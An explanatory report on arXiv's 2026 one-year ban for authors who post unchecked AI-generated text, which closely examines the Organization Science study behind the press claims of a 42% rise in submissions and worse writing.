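# The surge of AI-generated papers behind arXiv's one-year ban of May 2026

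## arXiv, the May 2026 penalty and the claims made about it

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online server where researchers post scientific papers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, without waiting for a journal to review them. On 14 May 2026 the head of its computer science section announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a paper proved that they had not checked text written by an AI system. News reports presented the ban as a response to a flood of AI-written papers. They supported this with some striking claims, among them a journal whose submissions had risen 42% and a fake paper that took 54 seconds to make.

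A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review, or without it. Preprints are older than the web. Steinn Sigurðsson, an astrophysicist at Penn State and arXiv's scientific director, recalled in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that the major institutes of the 1980s mailed out their preprints each week, but only to their friends, because postage cost money. As a graduate student, he sat in the hallway waiting for a professor to throw the copies out. String theorists later switched to email, and a postdoc named Joanne Cohn sent around the source files of new papers. In the summer of 1991, Paul Ginsparg, a physicist then at Los Alamos, wrote scripts to automate the job in less than a day. The resulting collection, arXiv, has since passed two million papers, Scientific American reported. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post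 on arXiv's blog, counted 40,363 submissions in September 2026.

In the fields arXiv serves, people often read its version of a paper rather than the journal's. CERN Courier's interviewer suggested to Sigurðsson that physicists read an article on arXiv first and often only there, and he did not disagree. He said several studies have found that most papers change little in peer review, though he likes to point out that adding the word "no" is also a little change. arXiv relied on reputation for much of the quality control that referees provide elsewhere. Its early users were professional researchers who posted a paper when they thought it was ready, knowing that colleagues would notice if it was bad. That arrangement depends on authors having read what they post, so unchecked text is a bigger problem for arXiv than its share of the papers might suggest.

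### Moderation and peer review

In peer review, other experts in the subject read a paper closely and question the work behind it before a journal or conference accepts it. arXiv's moderation is much lighter. Volunteers with the highest degree in their field check whether a submission belongs on arXiv and in which category. They can decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, plagiarises other work, isn't in normal scholarly form, or is a course project or research proposal. They do not give authors feedback, and a paper's appearance on arXiv doesn't mean anyone there has examined its argument or data.

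Most of arXiv's moderation happens between a paper's submission and its appearance online. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that papers by established authors whose earlier work caused no trouble usually go through, while new authors get a closer look. Typically the moderator glances at the title and abstract, often knows the people involved, and lets the paper pass. Software screens submissions too, and CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that a flag from a quality-assurance tool or a moderator can hold a paper back for review. The paper may be "completely deranged rubbish", in Sigurðsson's words, or it may be in the wrong category, fall outside arXiv's scope, or contain something odd that needs checking.

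Section chairs rank above the moderators. arXiv's governance page, *Who We Are*, lists eight subject sections: physics, mathematics, computer science, quantitative biology, quantitative finance, statistics, electrical engineering and economics. Each has an editorial committee with a chair, and the chairs sit on the Editorial Advisory Council. When arXiv reorganised in 2023, UKSG explained that the council acts as arXiv's editorial board and oversees moderation. In ordinary cases, a section chair seldom overrules a moderator's judgment of content and mostly reviews whether the moderator followed procedure.

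### The one-year ban

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty in five posts on X. He is an emeritus professor at Oregon State University and a pioneer of machine learning. According to his *Research Bio*, he has moderated arXiv's machine-learning category since 2007.

The thread (Dietterich, 2026) starts from the principle that anyone who signs a paper as an author is responsible for all its contents, however they were produced. This includes any plagiarised passages, errors or incorrect references generated by an AI tool. arXiv will act if there is "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". An LLM (large language model) is an AI system that writes text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Dietterich's reason is that after such a discovery "we can't trust anything in the paper".

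Dietterich gave two kinds of example, hallucinated references and meta-comments. A hallucinated reference is an LLM-generated citation to a work that does not exist. An LLM writes citations as it writes any other text, by generating likely words, so it can produce a sensible title and believable authors for a nonexistent work. A meta-comment is a chatbot's remark to its user that the authors left in the paper. Dietterich's examples include an offer to make changes to a 200-word summary and a note that the data in a table is "illustrative" and that the user should fill in the real numbers. The note about the data is much worse than the offer, since it suggests that the paper presents invented data as results.

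Both kinds of evidence suit a system without peer review, because a moderator can search for a reference or read a leftover remark without judging the science. References can also be wrong because of ordinary mistakes, such as a mistyped year or a garbled title, which is presumably why Dietterich required the evidence to be "incontrovertible".

arXiv allows authors to use AI. Under its moderation policy, they should report any significant use of text-generating AI, as they would other software or instruments, and must not list such a tool as an author. Boboris repeated in October 2026 that authors may use AI as a tool to support their research. So the ban does not apply to a paper drafted entirely by an LLM if its authors checked the text, although moderators may still decline it on other grounds. Authors who wrote a paper themselves could still be banned for a year if it contains one reference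 that a chatbot made up.

In Dietterich's thread, the evidence has to show that the authors did not check the LLM's output. Some of the coverage made this unclear. The technology news site 404 Media wrote that arXiv would ban authors who submit "obviously AI-generated work". Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* combined two of Dietterich's posts, so that clear evidence of errors or inappropriate language from an LLM appeared to be enough for a ban.

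The penalty bars an author from submitting to arXiv for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept each paper before the author can post it. This second condition makes arXiv much less useful to someone who uses it to make results public early, and Dietterich's thread sets no end to it. Two months later, Sigurðsson described something milder to CERN Courier. After the suspension the author can ask for reinstatement, and "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv will ask for work that has passed peer review. This restriction typically ends after three such papers. The two accounts leave it unclear whether the peer-review condition follows every ban, as Dietterich's wording implies, or only some.

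Every listed author is liable. Alex Kontorovich, replying to the thread, asked whether arXiv would ban him if somebody put his name on an AI-generated paper without his knowledge. Sigurðsson answered in July that joint responsibility applies only to people who consented to being authors. He said that adding someone without their knowledge is itself serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the institutions concerned. He also made an exception for the very large teams common in particle physics, whose papers can list thousands of authors. In those cases, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and discipline the member who posted without clearance. It would inspect that person's later submissions closely and might also suspend the member, but it would not suspend the whole author list.

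A case can start with arXiv's own screening or with a reader's complaint. arXiv runs what Dietterich called "a standard LLM detection algorithm" over submissions to pick out papers that need scrutiny. He conceded to a critic that both this pipeline and the moderators could be biased. Readers can file a Code of Conduct complaint about a paper already online. When one researcher replied that he had complained months earlier, without result, about an AI paper with hallucinated references, Dietterich asked whether he had used the Code of Conduct process.

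The penalty requires a more formal process than ordinary moderation, in which a moderator can decline a paper without the section chair's approval. In an email quoted by Slashdot, Dietterich told 404 Media the morning after the announcement that a moderator must document the problem and the chair must then confirm it before arXiv imposes a ban. A single offence is enough, but authors can appeal. A high detector score brings a paper to a moderator's attention, but the moderator must still find a fault in the text that meets the test.

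Dietterich added a fixed term to arXiv's existing rules, along with a description of the evidence that triggers it and the rule that one case suffices. arXiv could already suspend people and insist on peer review. Its Code of Conduct requires members to represent their work honestly, answer for their own decisions and follow arXiv's policies, and it provides for a warning or suspension if they don't. Its moderation policy lets arXiv restrict an author to papers that conventional journals have already published. CERN Courier's July report accordingly treats the ban as a matter of enforcement. Dietterich attributed the principle of full responsibility to the Code, but his wording comes almost verbatim from the moderation policy's passage on generative AI. The announcement was oddly informal. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, noted that the rule had appeared in a thread on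 X and not on a formal arXiv page, and FlowingData, a site about data and statistics, remarked that arXiv would do well to put it on its own website. The moderation policy states the principle of full responsibility but doesn't mention the one-year term.

### The claims in the press

Two short articles covered the penalty for a general audience and linked it to a wider surge in AI-generated papers. Semafor published *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) on the morning of 15 May. ScienceAlert reprinted an article from The Conversation by Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University, who argues that some sanction is reasonable but that this one is too harsh.

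Both pieces draw on *More Versus Better* (2026), which the AI task force at the journal *Organization Science* published on 27 April. The study describes AI's effect on the journal's submissions and reviews, and Semafor got its figures from it through Forbes. Both pieces also refer to *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's October 2025 notice about review papers (surveys of existing research) and position papers (arguments for a point of view) in computer science.

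| Claim | Where it appeared | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions to one journal have risen 42% since ChatGPT's launch | Semafor; ScienceAlert has "a dramatic rise" | *More Versus Better* |
| The writing has become worse | Semafor; ScienceAlert has "a drop in quality" | *More Versus Better* |
| Computer science is the field worst affected | Semafor | A Nature news report of February 2026 |
| A researcher made a fake paper in 54 seconds, about an experiment he never performed | Semafor | The same Nature report |
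| arXiv had already stopped taking some kinds of paper | Semafor and ScienceAlert | *Attention Authors* |
| About 1 in 8 biomedical papers contain AI-generated text | ScienceAlert | A preprint of January 2026 |
| Half of new articles online are "primarily AI-generated" | ScienceAlert | A study of May 2026 |

In these pieces, the 42% comes from a journal of management research, the 1 in 8 from biomedicine and the half from the web at large. These figures can make a surge at arXiv more plausible, but they can't measure it, because none of them is a count of papers sent to arXiv. Sigurðsson gave more direct testimony in CERN Courier's July report. He said that arXiv's rejection rates had climbed and that the number of submissions held back for review had climbed even faster, which put "a major strain" on staff and volunteers. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* also quotes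 an October 2025 statement in which arXiv said that submissions had risen in every category, but that the increase was "particularly pronounced" in computer science.

Semafor's brief contains two errors. It attributes the remark about "full responsibility" to the repository's "chairman", meaning Dietterich. He chairs one section's editorial committee, as the *Computer Science archive* page shows, and has never run arXiv. Cornell University ran it until 2026, when it became an independent non-profit with a board of directors. infoDOCKET (2026) reported the appointment of Penelope Lewis as its first chief executive from August.

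The brief also states that arXiv had "already banned all comp-sci review papers" because of an influx of fakes. Under the October 2025 notice, arXiv still accepts computer science review and position papers if the authors document that they have passed peer review at a journal or conference. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their own discretion, and according to 404 Media, arXiv described the change as firmer enforcement of existing rules. arXiv's complaint was that LLMs had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", which applies even to surveys whose references are all real.

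## One journal's records: the 42% rise in submissions

The 42% in Semafor's brief comes from the records of *Organization Science*, a leading journal of management research. Four of its editors wrote *More Versus Better*: Lamar Pierce, the editor-in-chief; Sharique Hasan, a deputy editor who chaired the journal's AI task force; and the senior editors Claudine Gartenberg and Alex Murray. The paper analyses all 6,957 first submissions (new papers, not revisions) that the journal received from January 2021 to February 2026, which came from 11,887 authors. It also analyses 10,389 reviews by 2,519 reviewers.

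Outsiders rarely see a journal's own records, which include the papers it rejected. A study of published articles covers only accepted papers, usually in revised form. Submissions are the right measure of a surge because editors have to deal with every paper that arrives.

Pierce wrote in *The March-April 2026 Issue Is Live* (2026), an Organization Science newsletter post, that the editors had produced their study within a month. The publisher's page for the study, formally cited as Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), gives 2 April as the date of both receipt and acceptance. The editors collected comments on a draft, but the study is an editorial in their own journal and did not go through the long refereeing that other authors face there.

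### How Pangram scores a text

The editors used Pangram, a commercial deep-learning detector, to find AI writing. It splits a text into windows of about 400 words and scores each from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). The editors averaged each manuscript's window scores, weighted by length, so the result approximates the share of the text that looks like AI writing.

The editors scored mostly abstracts, however. The journal's submission system doesn't allow automated downloads of the nearly 20,000 PDF files involved, and the editors estimated that scoring them all would have cost another $10,000. When a text fits into one window, as an abstract usually does, the score combines the model's confidence that the author used AI with its estimate of how much of the text AI wrote. A score of 0.5 could therefore reflect doubt about heavy use or confidence about moderate use. The editors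 treat the score as a general signal, not as a percentage of words.

A detector can flag human writing as AI (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). Pangram's developers weighted its training so that false positives are five times less likely than false negatives. According to *More Versus Better*, the company reports 99.84% accuracy on human-written text, or about one false positive per 600 texts. The editors also cite a 2025 evaluation by the economists Jabarian and Imas, who found a false-positive rate below 0.1% and a false-negative rate between 0.45% and 3.8% on text from four LLMs of that time. At the company's rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about 11 of the journal's 6,957 abstracts if people had written them all.

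Those error rates are for telling human text from AI text. They don't measure how often Pangram scores an abstract too high or too low when a person wrote it and a chatbot polished it, and many of the journal's abstracts are presumably of that kind. Pangram also can't detect AI use in the analysis or literature search if it left no trace in the prose.

The journal's older papers offer a better check on Pangram than the published rates. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so any high scores on abstracts from that year would mostly be mistakes. The editors treated the two years before its launch as a placebo period, and Pangram classed nearly all of those abstracts as human. They also found little sign that it more often misjudges people writing in a second language, as earlier research had suggested detectors do. Abstracts from before ChatGPT scored low wherever their authors worked.

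They then sorted the abstracts into four bands. The counts below cover first submissions after ChatGPT's launch, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| AI score of the abstract | How the editors describe it | First submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Little or no AI writing | 2,754 | 58% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | Collaboration, with the researcher leading | 771 | 16% |
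| 0.30 to 0.70 | AI has substantially more control | 717 | 15% |
| Above 0.70 | Mainly AI-generated | 473 | 10% |

The editors say these cut-offs are judgment calls and that others gave similar findings. Their own editorial scored 0.088, well inside the lowest band, although they had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to outline the discussion section and smooth awkward phrases, and an AI system had written up the definitions of their readability measures. A low score is therefore consistent with a good deal of AI help followed by heavy rewriting.

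Since an abstract is a small part of a paper, the editors also scored the six main sections of 230 full manuscripts. They picked 77 whose abstracts scored above 0.70, 49 from the middle band and 104 from below 0.30. Papers with high-scoring abstracts had high scores throughout, though lower in the methods and results than in the introduction, theory, discussion and conclusion. The editors also found high levels of AI writing in the bodies of papers from the other two groups. Some authors seem to have written the abstract themselves and left more of the rest to a chatbot. The 58% in the lowest band may therefore include a fair number of papers with AI-written sections. The sample can't show how many, because the editors deliberately chose a large number of high-scoring papers. They conclude that abstracts are a reasonable guide to the journal as a whole but not to any one manuscript.

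Pangram gave the team research credits and technical support, which the editors disclose in their acknowledgements. Under the data agreement, the company deleted the texts after scoring them and did not train its model on them. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from a finding that AI text is widespread. This calls for some caution about the bands, but it doesn't affect the 42% figure, which comes from counting papers.

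### The two windows behind the 42%

*More Versus Better* bases the 42% figure on a comparison of submissions from January 2022 to November 2023 with those from January 2024 to November 2025. The editors label the first period "before ChatGPT, but after peak-COVID". The label doesn't fit the dates, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and 12 of the period's 23 months came after the launch.

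This may just be a slip. January 2021 to November 2022 is also 23 months long, and it runs from the start of the dataset to the day of the launch, so one would expect the editors to have used it. If they did, they have not said so publicly. The version the publisher was distributing in June 2026 has the same dates as the 27 April version of *More Versus Better*, and the publisher's page for Gartenberg and colleagues carried no correction notice that month.

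The editors' newsletter essays about the study repeat the 42% figure without the dates. Scalene, a newsletter on peer review, quotes the second essay as saying submissions rose 42% "since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022". The last essay, Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III*, has almost the same wording. A press release from Pierce's university, WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, also gives the 42% and describes the two years before ChatGPT as the study's control group. That description is correct for the AI scores but, if the printed dates are right, not for the 42%.

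The study's totals allow a rough check, though the editors did not publish this calculation. Their table of editorial decisions lists 4,715 first submissions in the 39 months after the launch. Subtracting those from the total of 6,957 leaves 2,242 for the 23 months before it. The journal also publishes yearly figures. Organization Science (2023) counted 1,238 original submissions that year, with 11 days left, and Pierce (2025), in *It's the 2024 Organization Science Annual Performance Report!*, put the growth in 2024 at 22%.

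| Period | Months | First submissions | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to November 2022 | 23 | 2,242 | 97 |
| December 2022 to February 2026 | 39 | 4,715 | 121 |
| 2023 only | 12 | 1,238 | 103 |
| 2024 only | 12 | about 1,510 | 126 |

On these figures the monthly rate rose by about 24% after the launch, not 42%, but 24% is close to the lowest value that the totals allow. The table of decisions includes only papers that an editor either rejected without review (a desk rejection) or sent to reviewers. It omits papers still waiting for a first decision in early 2026, so the subtraction wrongly counts them as submitted before the launch and understates the rise. The editors' analysis of desk rejections over the whole five years covered 6,725 papers, 232 fewer than the full set. If all 232 arrived after the launch and are also missing from the table of decisions, the rise is 45%.

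The journal's winter closures also lower the 24% figure slightly. Organization Science (2025) announced that it would continue its tradition of closing to submissions for two weeks each winter. If it has done so every year, the 39 months after the launch include four of these breaks, while the 23 months before it include only one and part of another. The editors' two windows both run from a January to a November, so they don't have this problem.

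The journal received only slightly more papers per month in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's launch, than before, and most of the growth came in 2024 and later. Comparing 2024 and 2025 with 2021 and 2022 therefore gives a larger increase than averaging everything since the launch, which includes the slow first year. For the 2024–2025 comparison to reach 42%, the journal would have needed roughly 120 to 150 first submissions a month in 2025, which is believable after 126 a month in 2024. Reaching 42% with the windows as printed would have required about 145 to 160 a month, because their baseline includes most of 2023.

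The 42% is plausible as the rise from the two years before ChatGPT to the two most recent years, if the printed dates are a mistake. The editors and the press described it as the rise "since the launch of ChatGPT", which suggests the whole period, and for that the totals only support a range from about 24% to 45%. Even the low end means a lot of extra work for volunteers, and it exceeds the 20% rise in submissions that the editors reported for the COVID-19 pandemic.

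### Whether AI caused the rise

*More Versus Better* attributes the growth in submissions "primarily" to AI use and rules out growth in the field or a better reputation for the journal as causes. The editors' main evidence is the changing mix of papers. Before the launch, Pangram put nearly every abstract in the lowest band. Afterwards, the number in that band fell while every other band grew, and by February 2026 most submissions showed some AI writing. In *Easy is Overrated*, a blog post about the editors' first essay, Newport writes that the share of papers with minimal AI fell from near 100% to about 30%.

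Some of the press confused the growth in AI use with the rise in submissions. Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026) reported that the use of AI in submissions had risen by 42%, although it later quotes the editors' correct statement about submission volume. A 42% rise is far too small to describe AI use, which grew from almost nothing to a majority of papers.

The shift between bands doesn't prove that AI brought in more papers. Every submission falls into one of the four bands, so if the total rises while the lowest band shrinks, the other three together must grow, whatever the reason for the rise. The editors' graph would look much the same if ChatGPT had led to no extra papers, but half of the journal's usual authors had started using it to write their abstracts and a better reputation had attracted more submissions.

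The totals give some idea of how many authors would have submitted anyway and only started using AI to write. Before the launch the journal received about 97 papers a month, nearly all with little AI writing. Afterwards it received about 71 a month in the lowest band and 50 in the other three. If the journal would otherwise have kept receiving 97 papers a month, about 26 of those 50 replaced papers that would have been written without AI, and the other 24 or so were additional. The split is rough, and the replaced share would be smaller if the papers missing from the table arrived after the launch. Even so, the number of submissions with AI text is a poor measure of how many papers AI has added.

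Papers scoring above 0.70 averaged only 12 a month, about half of the smallest rise that the totals allow. This raises a question about the editors' statement that heavily AI-generated submissions account for nearly all of the growth. The statement fits the figures if "heavily" also covers scores from 0.30 to 0.70, which brings the average to about 31 a month, but many of those papers had human authors who kept at least some control of the text.

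The journal had other reasons to grow. A new editorial team took over in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Journals often receive more papers after such a change, and in a message that year Organization Science invited authors' best work and promised them less time under review and fewer rounds of revision. In July 2024 Pierce reported in Organization Science's *A Midsummer Night's Dream Report* (2024) that first submissions were up 22% on the same period of 2023. He hoped this was because authors had noticed the journal's "fast and fair process" and its team of editors. He also reported that the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles, had risen from 4.1 to 4.9, and that a new WeChat account had gained more than a thousand subscribers across China. Two years later, the same growth was part of the evidence for an AI surge. The later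 explanation may well be the right one, since the later study had data that the 2024 report lacked. Still, the increase came in 2024, and the new team and its outreach fit that timing at least as well as ChatGPT's launch does.

Special issues, which collect papers on one theme and have their own deadlines, add noise to any such comparison. Pierce expected more than 90% of the papers for one of them, on the Global South, to arrive in the last three days. A month before the deadline he had nearly 50, and he joked about receiving ten times as many. That deadline fell after the study's data ended, but the deadline for another special issue, on remote and hybrid work, fell within the later window. In April 2025, Pierce (2025) reminded authors in *New Issue of Organization Science* that they had three more months to submit to it. A 42% rise over two years means about 900 extra papers, so a special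 issue that attracted a few hundred would account for a noticeable part of the rise, unless the earlier window contained one of similar size.

But submissions also grew at other journals. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News?*, reported that journals using ScholarOne, the submission platform that *Organization Science* also uses, received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after a 17% increase the year before. Dahl runs ScholarOne, so these are the platform's own counts. A new editor or a special issue at one management journal can't explain growth across a whole platform, and the faster growth fits with LLMs having become better and more widely used. However, the counts don't include AI scores, and most of the growth came after the editors' two windows. They make it more likely that AI raised the number of papers submitted to *Organization Science*,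 but they don't show by how much.

### Business schools that count publications

The editors' best attempt to determine whether AI caused the rise compares business schools. Many schools base promotions, and some base bonuses, on how often their staff publish in a fixed list of journals. One widely used list comes from the University of Texas at Dallas (UTD), which since 2005 has ranked the top 100 business schools by their output in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. If AI makes papers easier to write, its effect should be strongest at schools that reward authors for the number they publish.

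Schools don't announce these incentives, so the editors inferred them from past behaviour. They compared each school's average yearly output in the UTD journals from 1990 to 2004 with its average from 2005 to 2020. They labelled schools whose output grew by more than the median "UTD Responders", assuming that these schools had reacted to the ranking. The editors then matched each responder with a school that had published about as much before 2005 but had responded less afterwards, which gave 48 pairs. The classification uses only data from before ChatGPT's release, so a school's use of AI can't have affected which group it was in.

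The test asks whether submissions from responders grew more after the launch than submissions from their matches. In the editors' notation, with *s* for a school and *t* for a month, the model is:

Y(s,t) = α(s) + γ(t) + β × (UTD Responder(s) × Post-ChatGPT(t)) + ε(s,t)

Y is the number of papers a school sends to *Organization Science* in a month. The term α(s) accounts for lasting differences between schools, such as size, and γ(t) accounts for whatever affected all schools in a given month, including the general spread of ChatGPT. The remainder, ε, is chance variation. The editors want to estimate β, the extra change at responder schools once ChatGPT was available.

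For all papers together, β is 0.101 (standard error 0.040), so after the launch a responder school sent about one more paper every ten months than its match did, relative to the gap between them before the launch. The editors also ran the model separately for each band of AI scores, and again without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, where the number of researchers has grown fastest.

| Papers counted | β, all schools | β, without mainland China and Hong Kong |
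|---|---|---|
| All | 0.101 | 0.067 |
| AI score below 0.15 | −0.005 | −0.009 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Above 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

The study's best evidence that AI led to additional papers is the row for scores below 0.15. The difference between responder schools and matched schools in that band is close to zero, and all of the extra growth consists of papers with some AI writing. If authors at responder schools had only switched faster to using AI on papers they were going to submit anyway, their papers with little AI text should have declined relative to the matched schools by about as much as the rest increased.

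This result is weaker evidence about papers that AI mostly wrote. More than half of the effect (0.060 of 0.101) comes from the score range where the editors consider the researcher still in charge. For scores above 0.70, the estimate is small and statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual thresholds. It is not significant even at that level when the Chinese schools are excluded. The editors conclude that "heavy reliance on AI writing" appears to be a rational response to incentives, but that is a stronger conclusion than their results support.

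The classification also has a weakness. A school could publish more after 2005 because it reacted to the ranking or because it was expanding. Schools still hiring in 2023 would have submitted more papers even without ChatGPT, and some of those papers would have contained AI text by then. The second column suggests this matters. Judging by the number of observations, the editors removed only four of the 96 schools, and the overall effect dropped by a third, to a value that is again significant only at the 10% level.

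Even at face value, the effect accounts for a small part of the surge. An extra 0.101 papers a month at each of 48 schools makes about five papers a month, compared with a rise of at least 23 a month at the journal as a whole. β leaves out growth common to both groups of schools, so AI could have had a much larger effect that the comparison can't measure. The editors call their measure of incentives noisy and ask for more rigorous work, and Organization Science told readers in the newsletter that the analysis "is not perfect".

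## The same journal's evidence on writing quality

Semafor's brief also repeated the claim in *More Versus Better* that the writing in submissions has become worse. The editors based this mostly on a 1948 readability formula, which measures something much narrower than good writing. They also compared editors' and reviewers' decisions on papers with high and low AI scores. Those decisions are better evidence about the research itself, but it is harder to tell how AI affected them.

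### How the Flesch formula works

The formula, Flesch Reading Ease, uses only the length of sentences and the length of words:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score means an easier text. Two invented sentences of nine words each illustrate the scale. "People share more knowledge when they trust their manager" has 13 syllables, or 1.44 per word, and scores 206.8 − 9.1 − 122.2 = 75.5. "Trust in management facilitates the dissemination of organizational knowledge" has 24 syllables, or 2.67 per word, and scores 206.8 − 9.1 − 225.6 = −27.9. The sentences make roughly the same point, and the 103-point gap comes entirely from the longer words.

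Academic abstracts tend to score between these two. According to the 2026 paper *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, a score near 25 is very difficult and suits professional and academic readers, while one near 10 requires doctoral-level reading. An extra word per sentence lowers the score by about one point, but an extra syllable in every ten words lowers it by more than eight. Management papers can hardly avoid long words such as "organizational", which has six syllables but is presumably not hard for readers of *Organization Science*. The formula also doesn't measure meaning, so the plain sentence would still score 75.5 with its words in random order.

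### The fall in readability

The editors scored abstracts of first submissions from 2013 to February 2026 for ease of reading. The average score changed little until ChatGPT's launch, then fell steeply. In January 2026 it was 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average abstract in January 2026 was harder to read than about 90% of those from January 2021.

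The 1.28 figure is much larger than the average change because it compares single months at either end of a steep decline. By a rough calculation from the editors' published averages, abstracts submitted after the launch averaged about 0.4 standard deviations below earlier ones.

The decline seems to be connected with AI. The correlation between AI score and Reading Ease is about −0.4, so the AI score alone accounts for about 16% of the variation in readability. By a rough calculation, abstracts from before the launch averaged about 0.13 standard deviations above the mean Reading Ease for the whole period. By the same calculation, abstracts from after the launch averaged 0.04 above the mean in the lowest AI band and 1.27 below it in the highest. Abstracts with little AI text therefore hardly became harder to read.

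Poor writers might be more likely to use AI, so the editors also compared abstracts by the same author. In the online appendix to *More Versus Better*, an increase in AI score from 0 to 1 is associated with a fall in writing quality of 1.36 standard deviations across all authors and about 1 between papers by the same author. An author's own style therefore explains only a small part of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because different co-authors may have written the abstracts.

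The editors go further and attribute nearly all of the decline to heavily AI-generated submissions, but a change in the mix of papers can't account for that much. Even if 30% of the abstracts in January 2026 were in the lowest band and the rest in the highest, which overstates the number of heavily AI-written papers, the band averages above imply that readability would have fallen by about 1.0 from its pre-launch level. It actually fell by 1.28. Either abstracts also became harder to read within the bands, or one of the two months was unusual.

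The editors' measures of style gave mixed results:

| Measure | How the editors calculated it | With more AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Share of words matching a list of buzzwords, filler phrases and overused verbs, such as "synergy" and "utilize" | Higher |
| Nominalizations | Nouns made from verbs or adjectives, per sentence, identified by endings such as -tion and -ness | Higher |
| Passive voice | Share of sentences with a passive verb | Lower |
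| Hedging | Expressions such as "might" and "we suggest", per sentence | Lower |
| Specificity | Points for numbers, statistics and named methods, less a deduction for vague words such as "some" | Higher |

Style guides usually recommend fewer passives and more detail, so by those standards AI improved the abstracts. The editors point out that less hedging could also be overconfidence. A more basic problem is that the specificity score counts a made-up sample size the same as a real one.

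Scientific prose was becoming harder to read long before chatbots. Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, found a steady decline in readability across 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015. A study therefore needs to find a change in the trend to link the decline to AI. *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* reports such a change across 67 eye-medicine journals, where readability had been improving slightly until October 2023 and then dropped. The median score was 30.7 in the two years before that month and 28.4 in the two years after, equivalent to about three extra syllables per hundred words.

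Preprints changed too. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) analysed nearly 640,000 abstracts from four collections, three from arXiv and one from the medical server medRxiv. After 2022, readability began to fall or fell faster in all four, mainly because words became longer. Sentences, however, tended towards fewer levels of nesting, which the Flesch formula doesn't measure. The researchers do not attribute these changes to LLMs alone, and note that only studies of readers could show whether the abstracts have become harder to understand.

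### Whether readability measures quality

Nearly all the reviews of the editors' draft questioned whether it measured writing quality. The editors replied that all the traditional measures decline significantly with AI use, which conflicts with a strong belief in their field that AI improves writing. But the traditional formulas they used (Flesch Reading Ease, Flesch–Kincaid, Fog and SMOG) all depend on word and sentence length, so they would give similar results whether or not they captured quality.

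Doubts about the formula predate ChatGPT. The European Association of Science Editors, EASE (2016), summarised a paper in which Hartley called the Flesch measure outdated, unreliable and often used inappropriately. Jana Thiel, a professor at the French business school EDHEC, objects that the measure rewards an Anglo-American taste for short sentences and common words. Thiel (2026) argues in *In defense of more and better AI in the production and review* that someone trained in German philosophy could write something of great intellectual substance and still score badly.

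In management research, difficult prose may even have helped authors. Armstrong's *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980) reported a correlation of 0.7 between the prestige of ten management journals and how hard they were to read. Armstrong also asked 32 academics to rate passages with the same content but different readability, and they rated the harder ones as more competent research. The study was small, but it suggests that easier papers aren't necessarily better.

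More recent evidence from the UK's national assessment of university research suggests that the connection is weak in either direction. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, compared the reading difficulty of abstracts with expert scores in 34 subject areas. Harder abstracts went with higher scores in nine areas and lower scores in six, with no significant relationship in the other 19. The researchers had to use each department's average score instead of scores for individual articles, which weakens any correlation. ChatGPT's ratings of the same articles rose with difficulty in 23 areas, so asking a chatbot to judge drafts may encourage authors to write densely.

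Readability also made little difference to decisions at *Organization Science*. An abstract one standard deviation easier to read was only two to three percentage points less likely to be desk-rejected. The Flesch results are good evidence that AI fills abstracts with longer words, but they are little help in judging the quality of the research.

### What the editors decided

At *Organization Science*, a deputy editor and then a senior editor can reject a paper before it goes to reviewers. Papers that pass both editors may get a revise and resubmit (R&R), an invitation to improve the paper and send it again. An R&R usually precedes acceptance but doesn't guarantee it, so Newport was wrong to describe the study's R&R rates as acceptance rates. The table shows the outcomes for first submissions after ChatGPT's launch.

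| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk rejections | R&Rs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 0.70 | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Some AI writing didn't visibly hurt a paper's chances. The R&R rates of the two lowest bands do not differ significantly (p = 0.387, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 39% of the time). The editors didn't report a test for desk rejections, but a simple one on their counts finds that papers with some AI writing were desk-rejected significantly less often (p of about 0.02). That could reflect better use of AI or, as the editors acknowledge, differences in authors and topics.

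The editors describe a sharp divide at an AI score of 0.30 and write that papers above it had desk rejection rates "nearly 30 percentage points higher" than papers below it. Their counts give a smaller gap. Editors desk-rejected 1,504 of the 3,525 papers below 0.30 (43%) and 736 of the 1,190 above it (62%). The difference is 19 points, a relative increase of about 45%, but the text reports 60% to 80%. Those larger figures fit a comparison of only the highest band, papers above 0.70, with each of the two lowest bands, so the editors seem to have attributed that band's results to all papers above 0.30.

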